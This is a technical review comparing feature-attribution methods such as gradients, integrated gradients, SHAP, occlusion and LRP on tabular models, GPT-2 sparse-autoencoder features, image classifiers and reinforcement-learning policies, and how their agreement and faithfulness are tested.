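Methods that follow the true effects closely can still rank the features differently if they use different baselines. Suppose an outcome is X₁ + X₂, where X₁ averages 0 and X₂ averages 2, and take a case with X₁ = 0.5 and X₂ = 2.1. With a baseline of zero, the IG scores are (0.5, 2.1), so X₂ ranks first. With the mean as the baseline, they are (0.5, 0.1), so X₁ ranks first. Across all cases, the two sets of scores for X₂ differ by exactly 2, so they correlate perfectly with each other and with the true effect. This is why Koenen and Wright trace most of the disagreement in rankings to baselines. When they centred each feature on zero before training, so that the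 zero baseline was also the mean, most methods other than plain gradients agreed.

Plain gradients did much better in another test. Only 10 of the 20 features affected the outcome, and the researchers checked whether those 10 ranked highest in each case. Plain gradients separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly for linear effects and for categorical features. They also did very well on nonlinear effects when training data were scarce, though Shapley-based methods did better with more data. IG and DeepLIFT, with the mean as their baseline, were clearly worse. They give a relevant feature a score near zero when its value is close to the mean, even though its gradient is still large, so an irrelevant feature can outrank it.

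The simulations can't show how much of the disagreement comes from baselines in general, because the effects were additive and the features were uncorrelated. Koenen and Wright's claim that their results contradict the disagreement problem seems too strong, because IG and DeepLIFT shared the padding-token baseline in the language experiments and the average tau between them for DistilBERT was still only 0.11.

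### A causal test on language-model features

Xie and Al-Moubayed's film-review study, published in October 2026, compared the methods on features extracted from the language model GPT-2 Small. The features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. The methods had to agree on the linear classifier, or *probe*, so the informative comparison used a probe with one hidden layer and 116 input features.

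The SHAP scores on this probe came from the library's Deep explainer, not KernelSHAP. They had a rank correlation of 0.62 with IG and 0.42 with gradient × (input − baseline), while the latter two had a correlation of 0.80 with each other. The baselines differed slightly because SHAP used 100 background examples and IG used their mean. The size of each feature's weights in the first layer, a simple measure of sensitivity, was almost unrelated to all three.

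They then tested whether the scores predicted causal effects. They increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how this changed the probability of the word "wonderful" relative to "awful". The table shows rank correlations across the 116 features. An asterisk marks those that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Method | With the size of the effect | With its direction |
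|---|---|---|
| SHAP (Deep explainer) | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| IG | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Gradient × (input − baseline) | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| First-layer weights | −0.011 | no sign to compare |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that they identify causes. The conclusion is sound, since IG and gradient × (input − baseline) agreed far better with each other than with the measured effects. But the attributions explain the probe's output, while the test measures GPT-2's own choice of words, so the low correlations in the table don't show that the methods explained the probe badly. Even a perfect explanation of the probe would fail this test if GPT-2 didn't use the features the way the probe does.

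Another problem with the test of direction is that it used each feature's average score over many sentences. For the linear probe, that average is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in 2,000 test sentences and its mean in the 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference and the sign of the average score are largely due to chance. The linear probe's weights don't have this problem and predicted the direction of the effect with a correlation of 0.41. Scores for individual sentences also predicted direction better than the averages did, though still weakly. Among features active in a sentence, the mean correlation for SHAP was 0.09 for the nonlinear probe and 0.14 for the linear one.

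In a final test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the rate fell to 52%, barely better than chance. The researchers suggest that a deletion changes many features, each too slightly to stand out.

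### An image benchmark

A May 2026 benchmark, *Playing the Network Backward*, scores methods against external tests instead of comparing them with one another. On a vision transformer and 565 test images, KernelSHAP placed 57% of its attribution inside the object, compared with 41% for plain gradients. It was also somewhat better at identifying pixels whose removal lowers the score for the correct class. KernelSHAP scored about 80 image regions and took 6.7 seconds per image, over 300 times as long as the gradient. A new method from the paper placed the most attribution inside the object, and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network, did best on the pixel-removal test.

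KernelSHAP had the best result on the *pointing game*, where a method succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. It succeeded on 96% of images, and gradients on 36%. But KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a region the same score, so it was counted as succeeding if any pixel in its top region lay on the object. When the researchers instead drew one pixel at random from that region, KernelSHAP no longer had the best result.

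The benchmark also compares each method's maps before and after randomizing the weights in most of the network's layers. A map that explains what the network learned should change completely.

| Method | Rank correlation of pixels | Similarity of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| IG | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.131 | 0.867 |

The KernelSHAP maps kept most of their edges because KernelSHAP's regions follow the outlines in the image, whatever the network does. IG used a black baseline, so bright parts of the image can show through in its maps. Two maps may therefore look alike because both contain traces of the image. The gradient maps changed most, but this doesn't make the gradient the most faithful method, and it did worse than KernelSHAP on the other tests.

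### What carries over to policies

The split between plain gradients and methods that use a feature's distance from a baseline should carry over to policies, because it follows from the formulas. The effect of baselines on rankings should carry over too. Many reinforcement-learning programs rescale each feature to a mean of zero before it reaches the network, so for those policies a zero baseline is the average state. Gradient × input and IG with a mean baseline would then use the same reference, which would remove one source of disagreement.

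The size of the disagreement is harder to generalise to policies. Swimmer has eight readings and Hopper has 11, about as many as the tabular datasets have features. But a walking robot's readings are closely correlated, and its policy may contain many thresholds like the braking unit's, so its scores may not match the true effects as closely as in Koenen and Wright's simulations. The near-zero correlations between pixels come from photographs and may not carry over to Atari, where many screens have large areas of a single colour.

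A policy also has several outputs, and two methods may agree about one torque and disagree about another. The signs of attributions matter more, because a torque's sign sets the direction in which a joint turns. Feature agreement ignores signs, so it could be perfect for two explanations of why a knee bent that give the same features opposite signs.

The states a policy visits are not independent test cases. Krishna and colleagues could report standard errors below 0.01 for the defendants because each was a separate person. But a thousand consecutive states of a walking robot may contain only a few dozen similar strides, so a standard error that treats the states as independent will be far too small. Averaging the agreement within each episode, then measuring how much those averages vary between episodes and between separately trained agents, gives a more accurate error bar.

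## What happens when several methods are run on the same trained policy?

A limited literature search found no study that runs saliency, IG, GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP on the same trained policy. Existing comparisons cover two to five methods each, and most include only one or two of these four. Different methods usually identify the same inputs as most important when a policy takes only a few sensor readings. When a policy works from images, whether the methods agree depends much more on how the researchers reduce thousands of pixel scores to something they can compare.

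### Compressors and a production line

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) compares gradients with SHAP on agents trained with PPO to control a tool factory's air compressors in four configurations. The simplest agent runs one compressor and has three inputs: the tank pressure, a forecast of demand five seconds ahead, and the compressor's current level. The largest runs three compressors and has nine inputs, five of which are forecasts. Each agent outputs a setpoint for every compressor it controls.

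Bezold and colleagues averaged each input's absolute gradient over 800 randomly generated states. They averaged absolute SHAP values over 120 states, with 1,024 random states as background data, but do not name the SHAP algorithm. Both methods ranked pressure first in all four configurations, and the first forecast usually came second. The exception was the agent with three compressors and three forecasts, where SHAP ranked one compressor's current level above the first forecast, while the gradients ranked the forecast above every compressor level.

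The gradients also separated pressure from the other inputs more sharply than SHAP did. Part of this difference probably comes from the inputs' ranges. After scaling, pressure ran from about −0.3 to 0.3 and the forecast from about 0 to 1. In one configuration, Bezold and colleagues plotted the SHAP values of both inputs against the inputs themselves, and both plots were close to straight lines. For a linear network, a SHAP value is the gradient times the input's distance from its background mean. If the inputs were spread evenly over these ranges, that distance would average 0.15 for pressure and 0.25 for the forecast. A pressure gradient three times as large as the forecast's would then give an average SHAP score only 1.8 times as large.

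Input ranges can't explain the exception, because compressor levels and forecasts both run from 0 to 1. A jump in the output might explain it. Bezold and colleagues mention a threshold at about half load for the fixed-speed compressor, and a gradient doesn't reflect a jump like that unless the state lies very close to it. But SHAP was applied to the sum of all the setpoints, and the paper doesn't specify how it combined the gradients of the separate setpoints. The two methods also used different samples of states. Any of these differences could have changed the order of two inputs with similar scores.

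Bezold and colleagues ran SHAP again on an agent with the same configuration but only five rounds of training. The compressor level now ranked first, above pressure. They call that ranking incorrect and conclude that attributions are informative only once an agent has learned a sensible policy. However, the barely trained network may have responded most to the compressor level, in which case SHAP's ranking was correct and the policy was bad.

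The methods can differ in more ways when the policy has more inputs. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, 2024) compares DeepSHAP with gradient × input on an agent that schedules production for a German maker of household appliances. The agent repeatedly chooses which of eight products to make next. Its 33 inputs are the overall fill level of the storage buffer and four values for each product: the demand over the next 24 hours, the demand over the rest of the planning period, how long the stored units will last, and a flag that equals 1 if the factory made that product most recently.

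Fischer and colleagues explained 103 recorded decisions, most of which chose product 5. For that choice, they list the ten inputs with the largest gradient × input scores and discuss ten inputs from the DeepSHAP plot. The two groups share five inputs, whereas two groups of ten drawn at random from the 33 inputs would share about three. For each of the five, both methods gave the same direction of effect. For example, a large stock of product 5 counted against making more of it, and a large stock of product 8 counted in favour.

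The inputs on which they differed follow a pattern:

| Only in the DeepSHAP group | Only in the gradient × input group |
|---|---|
| Last-product flags for products 1, 7 and 8 | Stocks of products 3, 4 and 6 |
| Stock of product 7 | Remaining demand for product 5 |
| Remaining demand for product 1 | Remaining demand for product 8 |

The baselines can explain at least six of these ten. The flags for products 1, 7 and 8 were usually 0. When a flag is 0, gradient × input gives it a score of 0, but DeepSHAP doesn't unless the flag's background average is also 0. The opposite happened with the stocks of products 3, 4 and 6, which stayed high and hardly varied. The factory already had plenty of these products, so it didn't make them during this period. If the background data came from the same period, DeepSHAP would give these stocks scores near zero, while gradient × input compares them with an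 empty store.

Fischer and colleagues preferred DeepSHAP because its scores more often matched what they expected from the agent's reward and from knowledge of the factory. This shows that experts found the scores plausible, which is weaker evidence than a test on the network. They also criticized gradient × input because it gave some inputs opposite scores for products 4 and 5 in a different week, when the factory made only those two products. But if the explained outputs were probabilities, an input's gradients across all the actions sum to zero, so when only two actions are likely, their scores must be nearly opposite.

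The study also describes XRL-Bench, a 2024 benchmark for explanations of reinforcement-learning agents. It alters important and unimportant inputs and measures how much the agent's output changes, but it doesn't compare methods directly.

### Objects on a game screen

Pixel scores are hard to compare one by one, so *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds them up by object. The researchers mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and repeated key results with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and their local blurring method. They trained agents on Atari games with PPO, DQN, A2C (which, like PPO, learns action probabilities) and QR-DQN (a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns). For each agent, they calculated the share of all objects' total score that went to each object, such as the ball, the paddle or the bricks.

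In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, LRP gave the bricks about 60% of the total attribution for DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. All four methods showed DQN and QR-DQN relying strongly on the bricks, but the exact shares varied. SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight in the A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did, possibly because its noisier maps spread attribution from the ball and the score display onto the bricks. In Space Invaders, too, the shares changed similarly during training under every method but differed in size.

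The researchers also built versions of Pong with two balls and different rewards, and generated explanations for 50 agents in each version. Within each version, all four methods gave the same ball the larger share of attribution, and the difference between the balls was clearest under LRP. But the gradient, SmoothGrad and blurring maps gave the agent's displayed score a much larger share than LRP did. The researchers suggest that these maps, which are less sharp, may credit the score display when the paddle is close to it.

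These results are good evidence that the methods can agree about differences between agents, but weaker evidence that the maps themselves agree, because the shares leave out the background. In the Pong maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring, the background received more than 60% of the total score, so the comparison between objects used less than 40% of each map's total score.

Adding up attribution over each object's pixels also favours large objects. If a map were pure noise, each object's share would be roughly proportional to its area, so several noisy methods would all give the bricks a larger share than the ball. Comparing two agents on the same screens largely removes this problem, since the bricks are equally large for both. The conclusion that DQN relies on the bricks more than PPO does is therefore safer than the conclusion that DQN relies on the bricks more than on the ball.

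A smaller difference was harder to reproduce. In another experiment, simulated arms had to press buttons that either stayed in place or moved. According to LRP, agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons more weight than agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009, ten agents per group). Plain gradients showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant at the 0.01 level.

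### Reconstructing the agent's move

In 2020, Chen and colleagues tested whether attributions contain enough information to work out what the agent did. They compared saliency, IG, SmoothGrad, SARFA and occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time and measures how the output changes. Some agents played Pac-Man on a simple grid, where each cell has a 0 or 1 for each type of object. Others played Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout from screen images.

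The reconstruction works like a vote:

1. Compute each feature's attribution for every action.
2. Let the feature vote for the action with the highest attribution.
3. Combine the votes, and compare the winning action with the agent's actual choice.

Distant objects often got high scores although the agent couldn't reach them for many steps, so Chen and colleagues used two rules that favour nearby features. One gives a feature's votes less weight the further it is from the agent. The other counts only votes from features within the radius that gives the best result. Each cell in the table shows the share of moves reconstructed correctly, first with distance weights and then with the best radius.

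| Game | Occlusion | SARFA | Saliency | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man on a grid | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.27 / 0.28 | 0.27 / 0.28 | 0.29 / 0.30 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.32 / 0.40 | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.17 / 0.33 | 0.18 / 0.38 | 0.15 / 0.32 |
| Space Invaders | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.29 / 0.38 | 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.21 / 0.27 |
| Breakout | 0.33 / 0.46 | 0.23 / 0.34 | 0.28 / 0.44 | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.27 / 0.38 |

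On the grid, occlusion reconstructed more than twice as many moves as any gradient method. The gradient methods barely beat random guessing, which would get about a quarter right because the agent has four moves. On the screens, the differences are smaller and less stable. In Space Invaders, SmoothGrad does best with distance weights and saliency does best with a radius. In Breakout, saliency is behind SmoothGrad with distance weights but well ahead with a radius. Chen and colleagues recommend occlusion, which does best in most of the games, but the table doesn't support a general ranking of the three gradient methods.

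The large gap on the grid may depend more on whether a method uses realistic inputs than on whether it uses gradients. If occlusion replaces a 1 with a 0, it removes one piece of food, which produces a board much like those the agent sees whenever it eats. Saliency measures the effect of changing a cell by a tiny fraction, although cells are only ever 0 or 1. IG starts from a grid of zeros, which has no food, ghosts, walls or agent, and takes 50 steps through boards on which all of these are partly present. Chen and colleagues recognise that this baseline has no meaning in the game and call finding a better one a significant challenge.

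They also report better reconstructions from action scores taken after the softmax than from those taken before it. The softmax removes effects common to all actions, but that can't explain the improvement, because the vote already cancels those effects by comparing a feature's attributions across actions.

A more likely explanation is that the gradient of an action's probability includes the probability itself as a factor. Suppose the agent takes actions a, b and c with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a feature's gradients for their raw scores are 2, 3 and −3. The gradient for b is the largest, so the feature counts as a vote for b. After the softmax, the gradients are 0.32, 0.14 and −0.46, so the feature counts as a vote for a, the agent's most likely choice. The scores after the softmax have an advantage in this test because they already contain information about which action the agent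 prefers, so the result is weak evidence about which output gives the better explanation in general.

### Comparing maps by eye

In earlier work, researchers often chose between methods by looking at the maps. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) notes that raw gradients do not usually give interpretable maps. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues applied IG, Grad-CAM and occlusion to policies for two simulated robot arms. Each policy had to move its arm to a target using a 64 × 64 pixel camera image, and some also received readings from the arm's joints. The researchers trained some policies with domain randomisation, randomly changing the scene's colours and textures to prepare them for the variety of the real world.

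Dai and colleagues found the IG and Grad-CAM maps somewhat interpretable, but judged that occlusion worked best overall and used only occlusion in the rest of their analysis. However, their Grad-CAM and occlusion maps also differ in what they show. They made a separate Grad-CAM map for each action and kept only positive contributions. Their occlusion score measures how far the whole vector of logits moves, so it has no sign and isn't specific to any action. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* explains that Grad-CAM's map is also coarse because it has the resolution of a convolutional layer rather than that of the image.

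The same study compares baselines more cleanly, because it changed the baseline while keeping the method fixed. IG's maps contained distracting marks with a black baseline and improved when the researchers used the average of many camera frames. Occlusion initially replaced each small area with a blurred version. Some agents responded to the blur as if it were the target, so the maps highlighted places that mattered only because of the blur. Filling the area from the average image worked better. These improvements were judged by eye, though, and a readable map isn't necessarily faithful. Dai and colleagues describe two agents whose maps differed strongly at a distracting object, although both agents' performance dropped by about the same amount when the object was present.

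In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods on agents for four games, using computed tests instead of visual judgement. All five methods alter parts of the image, so the benchmark doesn't compare them with gradients or IG. Huber and colleagues also warn that maps of Q-values can be ambiguous, because a Q-value depends on both the situation and the choice of action.

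### When the output or the baseline changes too

Researchers who introduced saliency methods for agents often applied them to different outputs. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a survey of how deep reinforcement learning papers use saliency maps, describes gradient maps computed from logits, blurring maps that measure changes in the policy, and object maps that measure changes in Q-values. Saulières lists perturbation methods for policies, value functions, Q-values and advantages. Anyone who compares two of these methods as originally published will therefore change both the method and the output being explained.

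The direct comparisons have similar problems:

| Study | Methods | Explained output | Baseline or replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bezold and colleagues | Gradients, SHAP | Compressor setpoints, summed for SHAP | None for gradients; 1,024 random states for SHAP |
| *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Atari and Pong) | LRP, gradients, SmoothGrad, blurring | Last hidden layer; only LRP weights its neurons by their relevance to the output | A local blur for the perturbation method |
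| Fischer and colleagues | DeepSHAP, gradient × input | Score for each product | Background data for DeepSHAP; zero for gradient × input |
| Chen and colleagues | Saliency, SmoothGrad, IG, occlusion, SARFA | Action scores after the softmax | Zeros for IG; a fixed replacement value for occlusion and SARFA |
| Dai and colleagues | Grad-CAM, IG, occlusion | One action at a time for Grad-CAM; all logits together for occlusion | Black or average image for IG; blur or average image for occlusion |

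For the production scheduler, we can separate the effect of the baseline afterwards, because the inputs have names and we can tell from the formulas which of them should differ. This isn't possible for the Atari maps. LRP may give less weight to the score display because of its propagation rules, or because it uses only the hidden neurons that matter most to the agent's output, while the other methods explain the whole hidden layer.

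The compressed-air controller would suit the missing four-way comparison. Its largest version has nine inputs, so KernelSHAP could cover all 512 coalitions. With the same 1,024 background states, that takes 524,288 forward passes per explained state, which is manageable for a small network. IG with 50 steps from each background state would take 51,200 gradient evaluations, and GradientSHAP could draw from the same states. Each method should explain one setpoint at a time. The network has a memory layer, whose contents would have to be the same for every method. IG, GradientSHAP and SHAP would probably agree closely where the controller responds almost linearly to pressure and demand, and differ more in states where a small change makes it switch on another compressor.

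### Order, sign and timing

Methods that agree on the most important input can still disagree about the others. For the compressors, both methods ranked pressure first, but in one configuration they disagreed about the first forecast and a compressor level. For the scheduler, half of the ten inputs differed. These are only a few policies, but the pattern is to be expected when one input has a much larger effect than the others. A change of baseline or scale can easily reorder inputs with similar scores, but it takes a much larger change to alter which input ranks first.

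There is less evidence on whether methods agree about sign, meaning whether an input raised or lowered an action. Both methods gave the scheduler's five common inputs the same direction. However, Bezold and colleagues compared absolute values, as did the Atari study for its gradient and blurring maps, and the occlusion scores for the robot arms are distances, which can't be negative. Comparisons of these absolute values and distances can't detect disagreements about sign.

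Gradients and SHAP should often disagree in this way, even when the policy is linear. Suppose a compressor's output falls by 2 units for each unit increase in pressure, and the background pressure averages 0. The gradient is −2 in every state, but the SHAP value is 0.4 when the pressure is −0.2, zero when it is 0, and −0.4 when it is 0.2. The signs therefore differ whenever the pressure is below average. Both are right, since the gradient is negative because more pressure would lower the output, and the SHAP value is positive because low pressure has raised the output above its average. The SHAP values that Bezold and colleagues plotted follow this pattern, positive at low pressure and negative at high pressure.

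The example also shows how two methods can agree on average but disagree about timing. If the pressure rises steadily from −0.2 to 0.2 during an episode, saliency gives it the same importance throughout. Under SHAP, it is important at the start and end and irrelevant in the middle, as it would be under IG and GradientSHAP with this background. An engineer looking for the moment when pressure mattered most would get different answers from saliency and SHAP, even though both might rank pressure first on average. Bezold and colleagues tracked SHAP values through two test sequences, one with changing demand and one with changing pressure, but did not track the gradients.

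In a rare example of agreement changing during a game, Chen and colleagues found that occlusion and SARFA tended to give similar results on the Pac-Man grid while there was plenty of food. Near the end, when little was left, SARFA began to link nearby features with moves other than the one the agent made. They suspect the cause is the part of SARFA's formula that measures a feature's effect on the other actions, but they don't know why the amount of food should influence it. A comparison that used only early boards, or averaged over whole games, could easily have hidden the difference.

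## Which method best shows what the policy relies on?

Comparing two methods' explanations doesn't show which is right, since both can be wrong even when they agree. To find out, researchers have to change something and observe the effect. They have deleted or inserted features and recorded the network's output, replaced trained weights with random ones, changed the game, and hidden a reading from the agent to measure the drop in return. These tests measure different kinds of reliance, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

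### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test replaces features with filler values, starting with those a method ranked highest, and records how quickly the output being explained falls. An insertion test starts with a state made entirely of filler values and restores the highest-ranked features first, so the output should rise quickly if the ranking is faithful. Both tests need only forward passes through the network.

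The results depend on the filler. At (1, 0.5), the braking unit outputs 0.5, and the table shows its output with either reading deleted.

| Filler (closeness, speed) | Output without closeness | Output without speed | Larger drop from deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.2 | Speed |
| (0.4, 0.1) | 0 | 0.1 | Closeness |

IG and SHAP both rank speed first with the baseline (0.8, 0.2) and closeness first with (0.4, 0.1). Each ranking passes the test that replaces features with values from its own baseline and fails the test that uses the other baseline.

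With two features, SHAP passes any deletion test that uses its own background data, whatever the network does. The Shapley value of closeness minus that of speed equals v(closeness) − v(speed), where v is the coalition value. Deleting closeness leaves v(speed) and deleting speed leaves v(closeness), so the two drops differ by the same amount. With more features, SHAP can fail the test, but the test still uses coalition values that SHAP has averaged over.

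Huber and colleagues measured how the filler affects an insertion test on Atari agents. The test uncovered about 1.2% of the screen at each step and filled the rest with either black or random pixels. They tested two outputs, the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage over the average action. The table shows the average area under the insertion curve for 1,000 Pac-Man states (higher is better).

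| Map | Output tested | Black filler | Random filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random numbers | Q-value | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SARFA with black patches | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurring | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random numbers | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Changing the patches from black to grey reversed the result for occlusion. Grey matches the random filler because random pixels average to mid-grey. When the fillers did not match, occlusion did worse than a map of random numbers. Han and colleagues' test on life-expectancy data also favoured matching methods.

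No method did well on every version of the test. Occlusion was best for Q-values and SARFA for advantages, although versions of LIME did best on most measures in Breakout. SARFA's Pac-Man maps never marked the displayed score, which helps to predict the return but isn't needed to choose a move. Huber and colleagues tuned each method's settings on the insertion test itself, trying 4,918 combinations, so the test results are probably better than they would be without tuning.

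Reversing the order of deletion can also change the ranking of methods. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that some methods score well when the most relevant features are deleted first but badly when the least relevant are deleted first. This happens even in tests that retrain the network after each deletion. IG and gradient × input often scored low in the image studies it reviews, but this inconsistency makes those scores weak evidence against using them on a policy.

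A deletion test can also miss a real disagreement. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines policies that plan delivery routes by repeatedly choosing the next stop. Altering the stop with the highest gradient score changed the policy's choice in about half of steps. On average, this rate was within 0.02 for gradients, IG and DeepLIFT, even though the methods highlighted different families of features. The test altered one stop at a time, so it may not have distinguished methods that gave the same stop the highest score based on different features.

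### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and checked after each step whether the map changed. A map that explains what the network learned should change. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, much like an edge detector.

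Huber and colleagues ran this check on their four agents, using 1,000 states from each game. Most of the perturbation methods passed; the exception was a popular blurring method, whose maps depended little on the output layer's weights. Replacing the blur with black patches made almost no difference, but measuring the change in the chosen action's Q-value, rather than in all the Q-values together, largely fixed the problem. Looking at the maps alone probably would not have revealed this flaw in the formula.

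LIME's maps also kept many of their edges, but this is less worrying because, as with KernelSHAP on photographs, the edges are the borders of the regions LIME scores, and those regions come from the image.

*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* disputes the criticism of guided backpropagation. It reports that the method gave the most stable maps for Atari agents and showed stronger contrasts for better-trained ones. The maps also helped the researchers find two programming errors in a network that was already scoring more than 3,000 points in Seaquest, which shows that the method is useful for debugging. But the researchers judged the maps by eye, and a map can reveal a broken layer while still highlighting edges that have nothing to do with the agent's choice.

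The test can also fail a correct explanation. Suppose a linear policy has two readings, which differ from their baselines by 3 and 0.1. IG multiplies each weight by its reading's difference, so the first reading will rank first for almost any random weights. IG can fail the test because this ranking hardly ever changes, even though the ranking is correct for every one of these networks. A changed map doesn't prove much either, because multiplying a useless map by a random weight would also change it. The test is best for detecting methods that ignore part of the network, and is poor at ranking the methods that pass.

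Combining randomisation with deletion gives a more informative comparison. In the delivery study, altering the top-ranked stop changed the decision in 49% of steps for one type of trained network and in 12% with random weights. For another type, the figures were 47% and 27%. Without the random-weight results, the two types would have looked about equally good.

### Changing the game

People usually want to know about objects and strategies, not pixels. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* collects 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. All of them equate bright areas with the agent's focus, and 40 also propose an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the 46 came with any additional experiment.

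The researchers tested three such claims by changing the game state itself, so the agent still saw a properly drawn screen. They used agents trained with A2C and made gradient, blurring and object-based saliency maps.

The first claim was that a Breakout agent learns to aim the ball at a tunnel through the brick wall. It was based on saliency maps, where the area around the tunnel is often bright. The researchers shifted the wall sideways, moving the tunnel but leaving it intact. The tunnel became less salient when they shifted the wall to the left and more salient when they shifted it to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the agent had not learned to respond to tunnels in general.

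In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers set the score to zero at intervals, changed it at random, fixed it, or made it count down. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same. Correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The maps correctly showed that the agent used the score, which most people playing the game would not have guessed, but their brightness didn't show how much a false score would reduce the agent's reward.

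The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, they found almost no correlation between distance and saliency (between −0.06 and 0.04 for each of the five enemies), even though the claim had seemed true when they watched the maps.

Huber and colleagues object that a failed claim doesn't show what went wrong, because the map may be unfaithful or the person may have misread it. For the tunnel, misreading seems more likely. A network could respond strongly to a gap on the right and weakly to one on the left, and a faithful map would show that. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence against inferring strategies from maps than against the maps themselves. The experiments didn't test IG or SHAP, but those methods also only score pixels, so someone would still have to guess the strategy.

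### Blinding the agent

Engelhardt and colleagues hid one reading at a time from the agents in their six control tasks and compared the return the agents still earned with that reading's SHAP importance.

To score each reading's importance, they averaged its absolute SHAP values for each torque over 1,000 states, divided each average by that torque's standard deviation, and averaged the results over the torques. Then, for each reading, they ran the agent for 100 episodes with that reading fixed at its mean. If SHAP importance shows what the agent needs, fixing a more important reading should result in a lower return, so the correlation between importance and return should be negative.

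| Task | Readings | Correlation | Variation in return explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 | 83% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | −0.829 | 69% |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.687 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | −0.557 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.530 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.036 | 0.1% |

SHAP importance is a good guide to what the policy relies on in the two tasks with eight readings and a rough guide in Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah, but it is useless in Hopper.

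Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of episodes in which hiding a reading with low importance had ruined performance, and in every case the robot fell over or reached a position that ended the episode. They suggest that SHAP is less reliable for unstable robots, where a small error can be irreversible, and that it may fail to handle interactions between features. The first explanation is more convincing because a robot that has fallen earns about the same return whatever made it fall, which leaves little variation for SHAP to predict. Averaging over 1,000 states also understates the importance of a reading that matters only in the few moments when the robot is losing its balance.

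Most Hopper agents trained from scratch with one reading removed did well. The exceptions lacked the thigh angle, the torso angle or the foot's angular velocity, so these three readings may matter to the task itself and not just to the original network.

The average return can also hide what happens when a reading is missing. A Swimmer that couldn't observe the angle of its front tip had either very good episodes or very bad ones. It could still observe how fast the tip was turning, but that speed is zero at both ends of the swing, so the agent had to guess which end it was at and stopped moving when it guessed wrong.

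Hiding one reading at a time misses redundancy, as in the saturated braking unit, where either reading alone could keep the force at 1. Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding several readings together often destroyed their agents' performance, even when hiding each one alone had little effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed also warn that when removing a feature has no effect, some feature may still carry the information.

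The experiment tested only SHAP, so it can't show whether saliency or IG would have predicted the returns better. Both would take little computation for the same agents and states. But someone who has a simulator and wants to know what the agent needs can skip the attribution and run the blinding test, which takes 2,700 episodes for Ant. SVERL's outcome scores also measure lost return, but with information hidden in only one state.

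### Rewards and actions

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, tested explanations by letting agents see only the pixels that each method selected. In the racing game Enduro, the average return was 820 with gradient maps, 1,741 with a blurring method, and about 2,800 with masks from a second network trained to preserve either the agent's actions or its rewards. Gradient maps also did worst in Seaquest and Space Invaders. But the trained masks had an advantage, because they were optimized for almost exactly what the test measured.

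A driving simulator gave a fairer test because the researchers could remove lane markings. The mask trained to preserve actions highlighted the left, middle and right lines, whereas the mask trained to preserve rewards mostly highlighted the right line. Removing the right line sharply reduced the return, while removing the left line reduced it slightly and removing the middle line hardly affected it, so the reward-based mask had correctly identified the marking the car needed most.

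Yang and colleagues describe the policy's attention to the middle line as redundant. It was redundant for earning reward, but their own measurements suggest that it helped determine the car's exact steering. They also retrained the policy on roads without a middle line and argue that its decisions then obviously had nothing to do with that line. This doesn't follow, because a network can still respond to a feature that was absent from its training data.

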